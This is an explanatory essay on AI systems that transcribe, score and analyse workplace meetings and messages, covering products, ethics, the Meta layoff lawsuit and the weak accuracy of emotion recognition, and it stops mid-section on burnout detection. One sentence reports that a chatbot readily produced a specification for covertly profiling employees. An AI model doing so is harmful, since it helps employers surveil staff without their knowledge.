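# Surveillance and Informed Consent When AI Monitors Workplace Communication and Meetings

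## What do workplace AI systems record and infer from messages and meetings?

Workplace monitoring is the systematic collection, for any purpose, of information about employees' work or communication. Supervisors have sampled phone calls and kept email logs for decades. Newer software transcribes meetings, analyses messages and calendars, and infers how people work, feel and get on with one another. Surveillance is monitoring that lets someone with power over identifiable people watch, judge or influence them. A company that counts how many of its software licences are in use is only monitoring, but a manager who opens a page showing that a named employee spoke for three minutes in yesterday's meeting is practising surveillance, even if the manager means well.

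Workplace monitoring reached conversation late, because most conversation went unrecorded until video calls became routine in 2020. *Recorded Work Meetings and Algorithmic Tools* (Cardon, Ma and Fleischmann, 2021) gives three reasons why a recorded meeting differs from an email archive. People say things aloud that they would never write, because they expect a conversation to stay private. A recording also captures a far larger share of what they communicate, and software can judge their tone and expression as well as their words. The study drew on interviews in mid-2020 with 50 professionals in the United States, China and Germany, and the Americans were already recording a quarter or more of their meetings on average. The interviewees were hand-picked early adopters, so the figure indicates where practice was heading, not how common it was.

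### One meeting, from recording to recipient

Eight people, for example, hold an hour-long project meeting on Microsoft Teams. One of them, Marta, joins six minutes late, speaks for three minutes in total and types two remarks into the chat. The team uses an AI notetaker, software that records, transcribes and summarises meetings.

By the end of the hour, the meeting has produced a sound recording, perhaps a video, and a chat log. Speech recognition has turned the sound into a transcript that gives a name and a time for each stretch of speech. By default, according to Microsoft's *Manage the attendance and engagement report for meetings and events*, Teams gives the organiser a report of when each person joined, when they left and how long they stayed. Marta can remove her name from it with a switch in her privacy settings, unless her employer's administrator has chosen "Always", which disables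 the switch. An organiser with a Teams Premium licence also sees how many attendees unmuted, turned on a camera, raised a hand or sent a reaction, as totals without names.

From these records the software computes contextual signals, which describe the circumstances of a communication, such as its timing, participants, speaking time or tone, rather than what anyone said. Marta's lateness is her join time minus the scheduled start. Her talk time is three minutes out of sixty, or 5 per cent. Where two stretches of speech overlap, someone may have interrupted; call-centre software reports this as "cross talk", and reports silences as "dead air". Tone is harder to compute because the software has to measure the pitch, volume and intonation of each voice. None of these numbers is a judgement yet, though product names can make them sound like one. Vendasta, a maker of sales software, derives a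 "patience score" from the transcript of a sales meeting, along with the share of talk time and the use of filler words. The score is named after a quality of character, although the transcript contains only words and times.

An inference is a conclusion that a system draws about a person or group from such data. One of the Germans whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed asked how to interpret a report that you talked for 60 per cent of the time: "was that good or not?" Marta's 5 per cent might mean that she was bored, that the meeting was about somebody else's work, or that she had a cold.

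Read AI's *What is the Read Score?* describes how one commercial notetaker scores meetings. The software estimates "sentiment", meaning how positively attendees react, from their facial expressions, head movements, body language and choice of words. It estimates "engagement" from many of the same cues, plus pitch, volume, intonation and proportional talk time. Looking away or leaning back from the screen lowers the engagement estimate. This is emotion recognition, the inference of a person's emotional state from their face, voice, words or behaviour. The software combines the two estimates into a score, rating anything above 80 "Good" and anything below 70 "Poor". For users in the EU and UK, the company excludes video and faces and uses only verbal cues. Any user can turn the scores off in the account settings.

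Each attendee also gets an individual version, the Participant Score. Read AI illustrates it with the example of a bonus. An employee who hears that another team will get one might show a sentiment of 82 and an engagement of 75, and the Participant Score falls between the two. If the employee's own team gets the bonus, sentiment and engagement might be 88 and 89, and the Participant Score is 92, higher than either, because high engagement "amplifies" sentiment. The score therefore reflects whether someone has just had good news, along with anything it may capture about how well they work.

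Other systems, which Cardon and colleagues surveyed in 2021, were said to detect communication breakdowns and strained team dynamics. Employers could use the results to predict how committed an employee was and how long they would stay. An estimate that Marta is likely to resign would use the same raw data as a measure of her talk time, but it would depend on several more assumptions.

Then somebody receives the result, and who that is determines whether the monitoring counts as surveillance. Marta's 5 per cent is feedback if only she sees it, but if her manager sees it too, he or she has a reason to ask her about it. Read AI's *Meeting metrics* suggests a friendly use, in which someone notices that a teammate has spoken far less than everyone else and asks a question to draw them in. That is considerate when a colleague does it, but the person who writes Marta's appraisal could use the same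 number, computed in the same way, to judge her performance.

Worker data may also go to recipients outside the company. A team from four universities examined nine widely used workplace monitoring platforms for sharing of worker data with third parties, as described in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data*. ("Bossware" is the critics' name for software that employers use to monitor staff.) Some of the platforms had passed names, email addresses and other personal data to hundreds of data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it, according to *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News.

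### What email, chat and calendars reveal without their content

The same four steps apply to written communication, but here the software can analyze metadata without reading what a person wrote. Metadata is the platform's record of a message's sender, recipient, time, length, and device. Calendars also contain revealing metadata. One that shows a one-to-one with human resources on Monday and another with a union representative on Tuesday reveals a good deal, even without a record of what was said.

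The best-known demonstration of this kind of monitoring concerns Office 365, the Microsoft suite that includes Outlook, Word and Teams. The campaign group Privacy International published it in June 2022 as *WFH*, drawing on a master's dissertation by Demetris Demetriades at University College London. According to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Office 365 has ability to ‘spy’ on workers*, Demetriades took a trial version of the suite and created one administrator account to represent the employer and two user accounts to represent employees. He logged the users in on a laptop and a phone, had them exchange messages and set up meetings, and then looked at what the administrator could see.

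The administrator could select a named user in the Teams control panel and see how long that person had spent on calls, how many messages they had exchanged, how many group and one-to-one meetings they had attended, and which device they had used each time. Privacy International gives the example of an employer who sees that someone joined the morning meeting from a phone and wonders whether they were still in bed, which the data cannot show. The suite's company-wide usage reports contained only combined figures, but an employer in a small firm might still work out who was behind them, which is a general problem with group reports.

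Two further tools went beyond metadata. "Audit", which is off by default, logged each user action and its time, including deleting emails and changing passwords. "Content Search" let administrators read users' emails, documents and private Teams messages. Employers have ordinary reasons to want both tools, such as investigating harassment or the leak of a trade secret, but Privacy International was troubled that users were not notified when an administrator turned them on.

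Microsoft did not dispute the findings. It replied that it hides user names by default, that only a few IT roles can see the user-level reports, and that revealing a name creates an entry in an audit log. The log is a safeguard if someone independent of the administrator reads it. The test used three accounts and shows what the software permitted in 2022, but it does not show how many employers used it that way. Individual settings may have changed since.

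Metadata can also mislead because it leaves out context. ABC News reported on Lannie Duong, a pharmacist at a medical clinic whose employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and asked in performance reviews why she took so long with each patient. The recorded times didn't show that many of her patients had several chronic conditions or that she often needed an interpreter.

### What language models changed

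Recording speech was easier than reviewing it, because somebody had to listen to the recordings. A call-centre supervisor could hear a handful of calls a week, and a compliance officer who searched email for forbidden words would miss anything phrased more carefully. As late as 2020, a Chinese professional in the study by Cardon and colleagues called the accuracy of automatic transcripts "barely acceptable".

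Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, have made monitoring much easier because they can apply a question in ordinary language to any amount of text, including transcripts of speech. Instead of relying on a word list, an employer can check every message for threats or every call for whether an adviser sounded sympathetic. Microsoft has used such models to build detectors that score the severity of hate and violence in workplace messages across languages. A Read AI feature answers questions by drawing on a user's meetings, email, Slack, Teams and Google Drive together, so the user can find a remark from a meeting months ago as easily as a file name.

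In October 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Co-op Legal Services had begun using OpenAI technology to record, analyse and score calls between its staff and customers. The firm, part of the British retail and funerals group, advises the public on probate, wills and estates. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) reports that the system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers pass and fail scores, which they use to analyse employees' performance. It covers dozens of staff, who may spend several hours a day on the phone, sometimes with people who have just lost a relative. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026), also drawing on the *Guardian*, adds that the company uses the data partly to find ways of raising sales.

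An employee contrasted the system with "occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes". The company agrees that monitoring now covers more conversations, but defends the change. It says that using AI to review every conversation helps it keep standards consistent and coach staff better. Rose also reports that the company says it has received no formal complaints or grievances about the system. That deserves some weight, but not much, because the monitoring was only a couple of months old and the employee who objected did so anonymously.

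Language models have also made such systems easier to design. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026), a plain request to the chatbot for a covert employee-profiling product produced a specification for inferring who was likely to resign, burn out or file a complaint. Nobody built the product or tested whether its inferences would be accurate.

### Four kinds of product

The products on sale differ less in what they record than in what they are for.

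An AI notetaker produces a transcript, a summary and a list of tasks from a meeting. Read AI, one such notetaker, also scores participants. A company or team shares a Read AI account called a workspace, where administrators manage members, settings, integrations and permissions for everyone. Read AI's two help pages on scores and metrics do not specify whether an administrator can open another member's Participant Score, which an employee would want to know before the first meeting.

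Personal productivity feedback is meant for the person the data describes. Read AI also sells this kind of feedback, under the name Coaching. It grades how clearly users make their points, how well they involve others and how effectively they influence the outcome, and it adds "insights" on bias and charisma. Notetaking and coaching can use the same recording, and they differ only in purpose and audience.

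Workforce analytics is meant for managers, and the clearest documentation of it comes from call centres, where the practice is oldest. A supervisor using Webex, Cisco's communications software, can build a report that shows evaluation scores alongside sentiment, cross talk and dead air, then filter it by team, agent or individual interaction. In Zoom's *Insights*, an authorised user can click on an interaction to play the recording, read the transcript and see its engagement and sentiment scores.

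These reports can use very simple arithmetic. In an example from NICE's *Agent Behavior Insights Report*, written for another call-centre system, six interactions score 10, 6, 0, 0, "not applicable" and 6 for a behaviour. The total is 22 out of a possible 50 points, or 44 per cent, which the report colours white for neutral. The average doesn't show that two of the five scored interactions received zero, but a manager can expand the team's row to see each agent's scores for each call.

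Employers use compliance and security review to find misconduct, leaks and breaches of regulation. In Microsoft's Purview Communication Compliance, an employer sets policies, the software flags messages that match them, and designated reviewers examine the flagged messages. Microsoft says reviewers can investigate email, Teams, the social network Viva Engage and employees' exchanges with Copilot, its AI assistant. A colleague may therefore read what an employee asks a chatbot at work. If the breach occurred in a recorded meeting, the reviewer can see the transcript next to the clip. The software replaces user names with pseudonyms by default, restricts access by role, and keeps audit logs of what investigators do. An administrator has to opt investigators in, but employees don't choose whether investigators can read their messages.

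Security products can focus on individual employees rather than individual messages. Wolfie Christl of Cracked Labs, a research institute in Vienna, documents software, some of it made by Microsoft, that ranks employees by the risk they supposedly pose, places them on "watchlists" and helps an investigator review their past activity and relationships.

Some monitoring fits none of the four purposes. Tech Times UK reports that in 2026 Meta tracked its employees' keystrokes, mouse clicks and screen activity to train its AI models, and paused the programme in June after more than 1,600 of them signed a petition.

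### How common the monitoring is

Product manuals describe what an employer could do with these systems. The figures on actual use are much weaker, and few of them separate meetings and messages from other kinds of monitoring.

Electronic monitoring at work is widespread, and largely unregulated in California, according to California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health*. ABC News reports that thousands of employers use technology to track workers' whereabouts, productivity and communications, but this count doesn't show what share of the workforce is monitored. Electronic monitoring can also include warehouse scanners, tracked delivery vans and office cameras as well as transcribed meetings, so even a precise rate would not be the share of workers whose conversations an AI analyses.

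In a California Labor Lab survey of California workers, people with a high school degree or less were around twice as likely as those with graduate degrees to have an employer monitor the speed of their work. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps employees organise, told the Associated Press that workers with the least power in the labour market tend to be the "testing grounds" for the more intrusive methods. She also said that many employers use these tools openly and have employee boards review them. Meeting analysis probably affects office staff more, though this is a guess based on the nature of the work.

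Burger King's plans suggest that speech analysis will spread beyond offices and call centres. In 2026 the chain was piloting an AI assistant in employees' headsets at 500 American restaurants and planned to make it more widely available by the end of the year. The assistant can detect whether staff say "please" and "thank you" to customers. The company says the purpose is coaching and denies scoring individuals for using particular phrases.

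The UC Berkeley Labor Center published *Bossware Comes to California* in October 2026 with a coalition of research and labour organisations. According to *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026), the report draws on the experiences of 25 California workers in fields that include healthcare, warehousing, software engineering, cleaning and hospitality. It names dozens of platforms and includes accounts of workers who lost their jobs and could not find out whom to appeal to. The director of one of the organisations behind the report told Lansing that the secret tracking of workers' emotional states was among the most frightening things they had learned.

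The twenty-five accounts can show that a practice exists in a given trade and what it is like to work under it, which neither a manual nor a national percentage can do. They are too few to support Lansing's summary that bossware is widespread across industries. The coalition behind them is also campaigning for new laws, which gives it a reason to seek out the worst cases.

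## When is monitoring employees wrong, and what can justify it?

Surveillance is usually harder to defend than other monitoring, but whether an employer has wronged anyone depends on more than whether its monitoring counts as surveillance. Few people would object to a bank letting an investigator read the messages of a trader it suspects of fraud, even though this is surveillance. If a company records every meeting but stores the files where no manager can open them, it is only monitoring, yet its staff might still reasonably mind.

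If Marta's manager can open the page that shows her talk time, the system is a tool of surveillance even if the manager never looks. Ordinary monitoring can also become surveillance without any change in what the system records. For example, when an administrator grants one new permission, a count of unused software licences can become a list of people who rarely log in.

Judging a particular case requires an account of what can make monitoring wrong. Writers on privacy and work have proposed several. Three apply directly to recorded conversation, and each is based on a different objection.

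### Norms, self-censorship and unchecked power

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory of contextual integrity most fully in *Privacy in Context* (2010). On this theory, people who share information mostly want others to pass it on in the ways that are normal for the setting, which is a different wish from wanting it kept secret. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer. Five parameters describe any such flow of information:

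- the subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender, who passes it on;
- the recipient, who gets it;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence, with consent, or because a law compels it.

Changing one parameter can break a norm even if the other four stay the same. Nissenbaum treats a broken norm as a reason to presume the new practice is wrong. Defenders of the practice can rebut that presumption by showing that it serves the purposes and values of the setting better than the old one did. If they couldn't, every new practice would count as wrong under the theory just for being new.

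The second step is also the difficult one at work, because a meeting has more than one purpose. Colleagues meet to solve a problem, but their boss attends partly to see who is good at solving problems. Norms can also follow practice. Employees who have been monitored through dashboards for five years may well expect it, and the employer could then cite the expectation it created to justify the monitoring.

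Autonomy accounts start from how watching affects the person watched. In *Privacy, Freedom, and Respect for Persons* (1971), the philosopher Stanley Benn argued that people who know they are being watched begin to see themselves through the observer's eyes. Secret watching doesn't have this effect, but Benn objected to it too, because it means people make choices based on a false belief about their situation. The legal scholar Julie Cohen applied a similar concern to databases in *Examined Lives* (2000). She thought that monitoring people's every false start would shift their choices towards "the bland and the mainstream".

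In meetings, people suggest half-formed ideas, ask what acronyms mean and say that deadlines are unrealistic. Most would do this less readily if a transcript with their name on it were going to the head of department. Experiments are needed to show how much people change their behaviour. Some of the change is also welcome, since a bully who stops because of the recording loses nothing worth protecting.

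The third objection concerns power, including power that nobody uses. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) revived an old definition of freedom, under which a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could turn cruel at any time without answering to anyone. Pettit calls this domination. In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson applies the idea to firms. She argues that an employer is a government because it gives orders and punishes disobedience, and that it is a private one when its workers have no say in how it runs and no standing to demand an explanation. She is writing mainly about the United States, where most employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason.

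Anderson argues that an employer can be a dictator even though employees can leave, just as a ruler can be a dictator even if the subjects are free to emigrate. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a response printed in the same book, is less worried. He argues that firms have to compete for staff, and that some rules restricting one worker exist because other workers want them. His point is fair for software engineers in a boom but weaker for a call-centre worker in a town with one call centre. Anderson would keep managers, but she wants to make it easier for employees to leave, and she wants rules that bind the people who make them, some rights that no employer can override, and a voice for employees in how the firm governs them.

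### One figure, four recipients

Suppose the notetaker's record shows that in the eight-person meeting where Marta spoke for 5 per cent of the time, her colleague Jonas spoke for 62 per cent, or about 37 minutes of the hour. He may have been presenting, answering questions or talking over everybody.

If only Jonas sees the figure, it is hard to say how the monitoring wrongs him. The software sends him his own talk time as private feedback, and no norm of office life forbids that. He may talk less as a result, but that is his choice. The remaining worry is domination. If an administrator could later let managers see the figure by changing one setting, Jonas already depends on the company's goodwill, even though no one else has seen it yet.

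If the team sees the number, his colleagues learn little from it, because they sat through all 37 minutes of the meeting. But the number lasts longer than their memory of the meeting, and they probably see everyone else's too. Marta, who had a cold, now has a 5 next to her name. Cohen's worry applies, with colleagues as the audience. Colleagues cannot dismiss each other, so Anderson's worry hardly applies unless one of the eight leads the team.

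Sending the figure to the manager is the difficult case. Managers have always judged people by what they see, and one who attended the meeting would have noticed that Jonas talked a lot, so on Nissenbaum's account the figure may break no norm. But a manager who was absent receives information that used to stay among those present, without the discussion that would explain it. For autonomy this may be the worst of the four destinations, because the figure is reported after every meeting and Jonas learns to limit his questions. Whether it also counts as domination depends on whether he can see what the manager sees, dispute it, and rely on a rule about what it may affect.

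If the company adds the figure to the file it uses to choose people for layoffs, that is wrong on all three accounts, at least at first sight. Information gathered to improve meetings becomes evidence for dismissal. Anyone who hears of this will start talking with the record in mind. And whoever uses the figure to dismiss Jonas may never have to explain why.

The accounts disagree about how to fix this. Suppose the company announces in January that talk time will count in any future layoffs. That partly answers Nissenbaum, since employees can no longer claim they expected something else, but the company would still have to show that talk time is closely related to doing the job well. For Cohen, the announcement makes the problem worse, because everyone now performs for the microphone. For Anderson, it changes little, because employees know the rule but had no part in making it. A rule negotiated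 by an elected staff body, with a right of appeal, would meet most of Anderson's objection but not Cohen's. It therefore seems better to treat the three as separate complaints, each needing its own answer, than as rival theories from which an employer may pick the most convenient.

### The employer's case

Employers have a good deal to say in reply, and their best arguments concern people other than themselves.

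A firm that holds medical records or clients' savings has a duty to protect those clients, and some thefts are committed by employees. An employee who copies ten thousand files the week before leaving for a competitor looks like any other employee until someone compares that week's log with the previous month's, and a company that keeps no logs may first learn of the theft from its customers.

Harassment is an even stronger reason to let employers access workplace messages. Without a record, an investigation has only one person's word against another's, and the more senior person tends to win. The person who benefits most from saved messages is often a junior employee who could not otherwise prove the harassment. A rule barring employers from accessing any workplace chat would protect the harasser's privacy while denying that employee the evidence.

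The law requires employers to keep some records. For example, the European Union's MiFID II directive requires investment firms to record phone calls and electronic messages about client orders and to keep them for at least five years. A trader in Frankfurt who objects to this recording is therefore objecting to a legal requirement rather than the bank's own policy.

Monitoring can also reveal overload. Calendar and email records can show that someone has spent seven hours a day in meetings for a month and answered email at midnight. People in that position often don't complain, because they fear looking weak or have stopped noticing, and their manager may see only that the work arrives on time.

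A more general reason for monitoring is that managers will judge their staff whether or not software measures anything. Without a record, they usually rely on their impressions, which favour people who are loud, nearby and similar to them. A quiet employee might be glad of a transcript if a colleague keeps taking credit for the employee's suggestions.

These are real justifications, and a critic who ignores them misses the reasons employers actually have. But each supports only a particular kind of monitoring. The danger of theft justifies logging file access and letting an investigator open the logs for a stated reason, but not estimating who sounded bored in a meeting. A harassment complaint justifies searching the messages between two people. A duty to keep recordings for a regulator doesn't justify scoring the speakers' charisma. An overload warning could go to the overloaded employee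 first. European law turns this matching of means to ends into a formal test of proportionality. The general argument about managers' impressions would justify more kinds of monitoring, but only if the software's figure is a better guide than the impression it replaces, and nobody has shown that for Jonas's 62 per cent.

### Does owning the equipment settle the matter?

One further justification needs no particular purpose, which may explain its popularity. The company owns the laptop, so the company may look at what is on it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

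1. The employer owns the devices, accounts and network.
2. An owner may decide how other people use the property.
3. Deciding how they use it includes recording what they do with it.
4. Whoever may record something may draw any conclusion from the record and act on it.

It would follow that an employer may infer whatever it likes about its staff from their messages and meetings.

The first premise is often true, but it fails when employees use their own phones, and in meetings with clients and contractors it is true of only one end of the call. The second premise is true within limits. For example, an employer can forbid gambling on its laptops.

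The third justification, ownership, is much less secure. A hotel owns its rooms, but a guest can still object to a camera in the shower, and an employee can object to one in the office toilets. American courts have nevertheless favored employers in disputes over email. In *Smyth v. Pillsbury* (1996), a federal court in Pennsylvania rejected the claim of a manager whom Pillsbury had dismissed over his emails, even though he said the company had assured staff that it would not use their email against them. The case shows how strongly owning a system can protect an employer in court. It also illustrates domination, since the company could break its assurance without legal consequences.

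Even someone who grants the third premise should reject the fourth, because owning a channel does not settle what the owner may infer about the people who use it. Software might estimate from Jonas's voice and calendar that he is depressed, or that he is looking for another job. If true, these facts about Jonas would be just as true if he had made the same calls on his own phone, so owning the laptop gives his employer no special claim to them.

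An employer's best response is that it pays for Jonas's working hours as well as his laptop, and someone who pays for work may check that the work gets done. This is reasonable, but the argument no longer depends on who owns the equipment, so it applies equally to a carpenter who brings his own tools. Because wages buy work, paying them gives the employer a claim to know about Jonas's work, but not about his mood, his health or his opinion of trade unions.

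### Secondary use and the Meta layoffs

Secondary use is the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, and it needs its own justification. An employer with good reason to log file access for security does not therefore have a reason to use the logs in appraisals. In Nissenbaum's terms, that use changes both the recipient and the transmission principle. Employers are tempted to reuse data because it already exists, reusing it costs almost nothing, and employees have usually stopped thinking about it.

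A current American lawsuit shows what employees fear from such reuse, and how hard it is to find out whether it happened. In April 2026, Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. On 13 July, 26 current and former employees selected for the layoffs sued in a federal court in California. They allege that Meta used activity data and algorithmically assisted performance rankings to help choose whom to lay off, according to the Associated Press report *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026).

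*Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) lists the sources that the complaint says Meta used in its layoff decisions. They include a productivity score drawn from keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history, messages and email. The others are dashboards showing how much each employee used AI tools, AI-assisted performance reviews, an in-house assistant called Metamate, and "second brain" agents trained on employees' own communications and documents. If the allegation is true, employees trained assistants on their own files, presumably to work faster, and Meta then used those assistants to help decide whether they kept their jobs. The complaint contrasts these sources with "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work", a phrase quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026).

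Meta employees could not opt out of the keystroke tracking that the company used to train its AI models, according to Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training*. But nobody has publicly shown that the tracking data reached the people who drew up the layoff list.

The plaintiffs' central complaint is that Meta made no allowance for leave. Suppose a score adds up each person's recorded activity over a year, and one employee takes four months of parental leave. That employee will score two thirds of what an equally busy colleague scores. Dividing each score by the months worked would correct this. According to Outlook Business' *H-1B Employees Sue Meta, Cite Deportation Risk After AI-Driven Layoffs*, one engineer claims that his ratings fell after he took time off to recover from an injury, and one woman claims that she learned of her dismissal two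 days before giving birth.

About half of the 26 had taken leave for pregnancy, a new child or a sick relative. Because women take more such leave, lawyers for the 26 also argue "disparate impact". Under this American legal doctrine, a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory if it falls more heavily on a protected group and the job does not require it. Federal family and medical leave law separately forbids employers from counting protected leave as a "negative factor" in any employment decision, as Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta’s Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* explains.

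The main claims rest on laws about leave, disability and discrimination, and hardly at all on the reuse of data itself. A score that corrected perfectly for leave might satisfy all of those laws. But Nissenbaum could still object that data gathered to run a computer network had ended up in a layoff file, and Anderson could object that nobody had asked the employees.

Meta denies the allegations. Its spokesperson said that such decisions "were and are made by people, not AI". Linh Doan, a human resources director, said in sworn evidence that business leaders had selected people by job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. According to Doan, no AI made any selection, and leave and disability played no part.

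The two accounts conflict, but perhaps less than they seem to. People can make a decision and still rely on a rating that software helped produce, and Meta's own list includes past performance ratings. Wiessner reported for Reuters, in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*, that Meta has also denied using employees' AI usage in performance reviews. Only Meta's internal records could show whether other activity data affected the ratings.

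On 17 July the judge, William Orrick, refused to issue a temporary restraining order to halt the dismissals. He found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions going to the merits", a lower bar than showing that they would probably win. But they had no evidence to rebut Meta's declaration because, in his words, "they were not in the rooms where it happened". Orrick did not find that Meta's account was true. *'Wave of the Future'* (Black, 2026) reports that he said disclosure of evidence during arbitration would be needed to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses.

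Money could later make up for most of the harms that the plaintiffs described, such as lost pay, shares and health insurance, so those harms did not justify an emergency order. Orrick thought immigration status was different. Four of the 26 held visas that Meta sponsored and had up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* quotes Orrick as calling this harm "likely" irreparable. He did not stop their dismissals either, but he ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected them.

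The plaintiffs then sought a preliminary injunction, which would have preserved their jobs for longer. Meta replied that granting one would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent for business operations", according to MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026). *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 24 August, the latest reported step, Orrick said the plaintiffs were unlikely to get the injunction. The evidence so far had not persuaded him that they would probably succeed, and he thought arbitration was the better place for their claims, including their request for an independent audit of the layoffs. At that point no court had decided whether Meta used activity data or AI to choose whom to dismiss.

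Arbitration may resolve a dispute without making the result public. Meta's employees signed agreements to settle disputes individually and in private. Christine Webber, a lawyer who represents employees but is not involved in the case, told Wiessner that even a worker who proved that a system discriminates would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees".

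## How accurate is the monitoring, and how does it affect employees?

Meta's internal records could show whether activity data was used in its layoff decisions, but experiments are needed to test whether such data is a good guide to anyone's work or state of mind. The effects on employees need separate study, because even perfectly accurate monitoring might make people miserable, and inaccurate monitoring can change how they behave if they believe it is accurate.

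Anyone with the recording and a stopwatch can verify that Marta spoke for 5 per cent of the meeting. A claim that she was bored is harder to check, because a researcher must first decide what counts as the right answer. It could be the emotion an actor was trying to show, the emotion onlookers think they see, or the emotion the person reports feeling. An employer who wants to know how staff feel needs software that matches people's own reports, but large training datasets usually contain only onlookers' labels. A vendor can therefore truthfully claim high accuracy at matching those labels without having tested whether the software matches what staff say they feel.

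Self-reports also have faults, though they are still the closest thing to a standard for what a person feels. *WELD* (2025), which presents several years of facial-expression data from one workplace's existing security cameras, points out that surveys rely on faulty recall and capture feelings once a week at best. Employees may also hide their unhappiness from a survey that their employer runs.

### Faces

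An expression is good evidence of an emotion if people usually make it when they feel that emotion and seldom make it otherwise. *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed more than 1,000 published findings and concluded that the familiar expressions meet neither condition well. Adults in urban cultures scowled only about 30 per cent of the time when they were angry, according to Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling*. At that rate, software that identified anger by scowls would miss about 70 per cent of angry people, and it would also flag people who scowl when they concentrate. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, the researchers concluded that a smile is not reliable evidence of happiness, or a frown of sadness,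 although much current software treats them as if they were.

Even professional actors don't reliably make the standard facial expression for an emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 emotions. They were moderately consistent only for fear, happiness and surprise. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* cites a meta-analysis in which facial expressions and self-reported emotions agreed only modestly or poorly. One reason it suggests is that facial expressions are often messages to other people. An "angry" face can express condemnation, and a "sad" one disappointment, so a frown in a budget meeting may express disapproval of the budget.

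The best evidence that faces do carry information about emotion comes from large samples. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to what they saw. Averaged over many people, facial expressions predicted average feelings well, although individuals varied widely. But an average over many people reacting to the same thing is very different from a score for one employee in a meeting of eight. The signal is even weaker for finer distinctions, such as those between positive emotions. In *More than just smiling*, people were 28 per cent more likely to raise their cheeks in amusement than across a set of 22 positive emotions, an effect which the study classes as small.

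A small test from May 2026 comes closer to a video call. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) compared a face-reading module's output with what users of a conversational AI said they felt. Users reported "attention" eight times, and the module labelled five of those cases "disgust". It mostly labelled calm faces as angry, disgusted or sad. Eight cases are too few to establish an error rate, but the mistake is easy to understand because people look serious when they concentrate, as many do in meetings.

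Some developers are candid about the limits of their tools. *MindMirror* (2026), a support tool for digital workers, includes a classifier tested on 6,767 photographs of faces labelled with emotions such as "happy" and "angry". Its documentation describes the benchmark as a test of expression classification and "not psychological state recognition". Commercial dashboards would be more useful if they included the same disclaimer.

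### Voices and words

Many notetakers can analyse speech instead of faces. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested how well models can use speech to predict speakers' own reports of their emotions. They trained the models on podcast clips that observers had labelled for valence (how negative or positive the speaker seemed) and activation (how calm or excited the speaker seemed). They scored the results by concordance, which is 1 when two sets of ratings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

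A model that analyzed the voice in 273 recorded monologues scored 0.48 for activation (how energized the speaker felt) against observers' ratings, but 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings. The model had learned to match observers' ratings moderately well, but the observers had also misjudged the speakers. Valence (how positive or negative the speaker felt) was easier to predict. Models that used the transcripts, including one of OpenAI's open-weight language models, scored about 0.3 against the speakers' own ratings.

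Agreement was much higher when people talked about something that mattered to them. The OpenAI model scored 0.8 for valence on the most personally significant monologues, while scores for the least significant ones were close to zero. The researchers used a language model to rate significance and checked only a tenth of its ratings by hand, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. If the pattern holds at work, software would identify an employee's feelings most accurately when the employee talks about something like a divorce or a sick child, and least accurately during the routine talk, such as about delivery dates, that takes up most meetings.

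Written messages give similar results. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users to submit 729 of their own posts and mark the emotions in each, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Human readers and five language models then labelled the same posts. When the models named an emotion, they matched the writer about 38 per cent of the time, averaged across emotions, and they found half of the emotions that writers had marked. The human readers did worse, so a manager who distrusts the software and reads employees' emails personally may judge their emotions no more accurately.

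Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger. But *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) describes a later language-model system that still had trouble judging how intense emotions were. Its estimates of how aroused people were correlated with their own reports at only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect. One participant said it was harder to judge "how upset you are" without seeing a face. Better models will extract more from the words, but they can't recover a feeling that the speaker kept out of both words and voice, as people at work often do out of politeness.

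### Burnout and patterns of activity

Systems that are meant to detect burnout or disengagement usually track behaviour over weeks, which should be more informative than a single expression. The best recent workplace test, *TrustmeWatcher* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), is modest. It followed 17 knowledge workers at their own desks between July 2025 and March 2026. Software logged their applications, typing and mouse movements, and the workers rated their mood, tiredness, stress, productivity and other states several times a day. A model then predicted the ratings from the logged activity.

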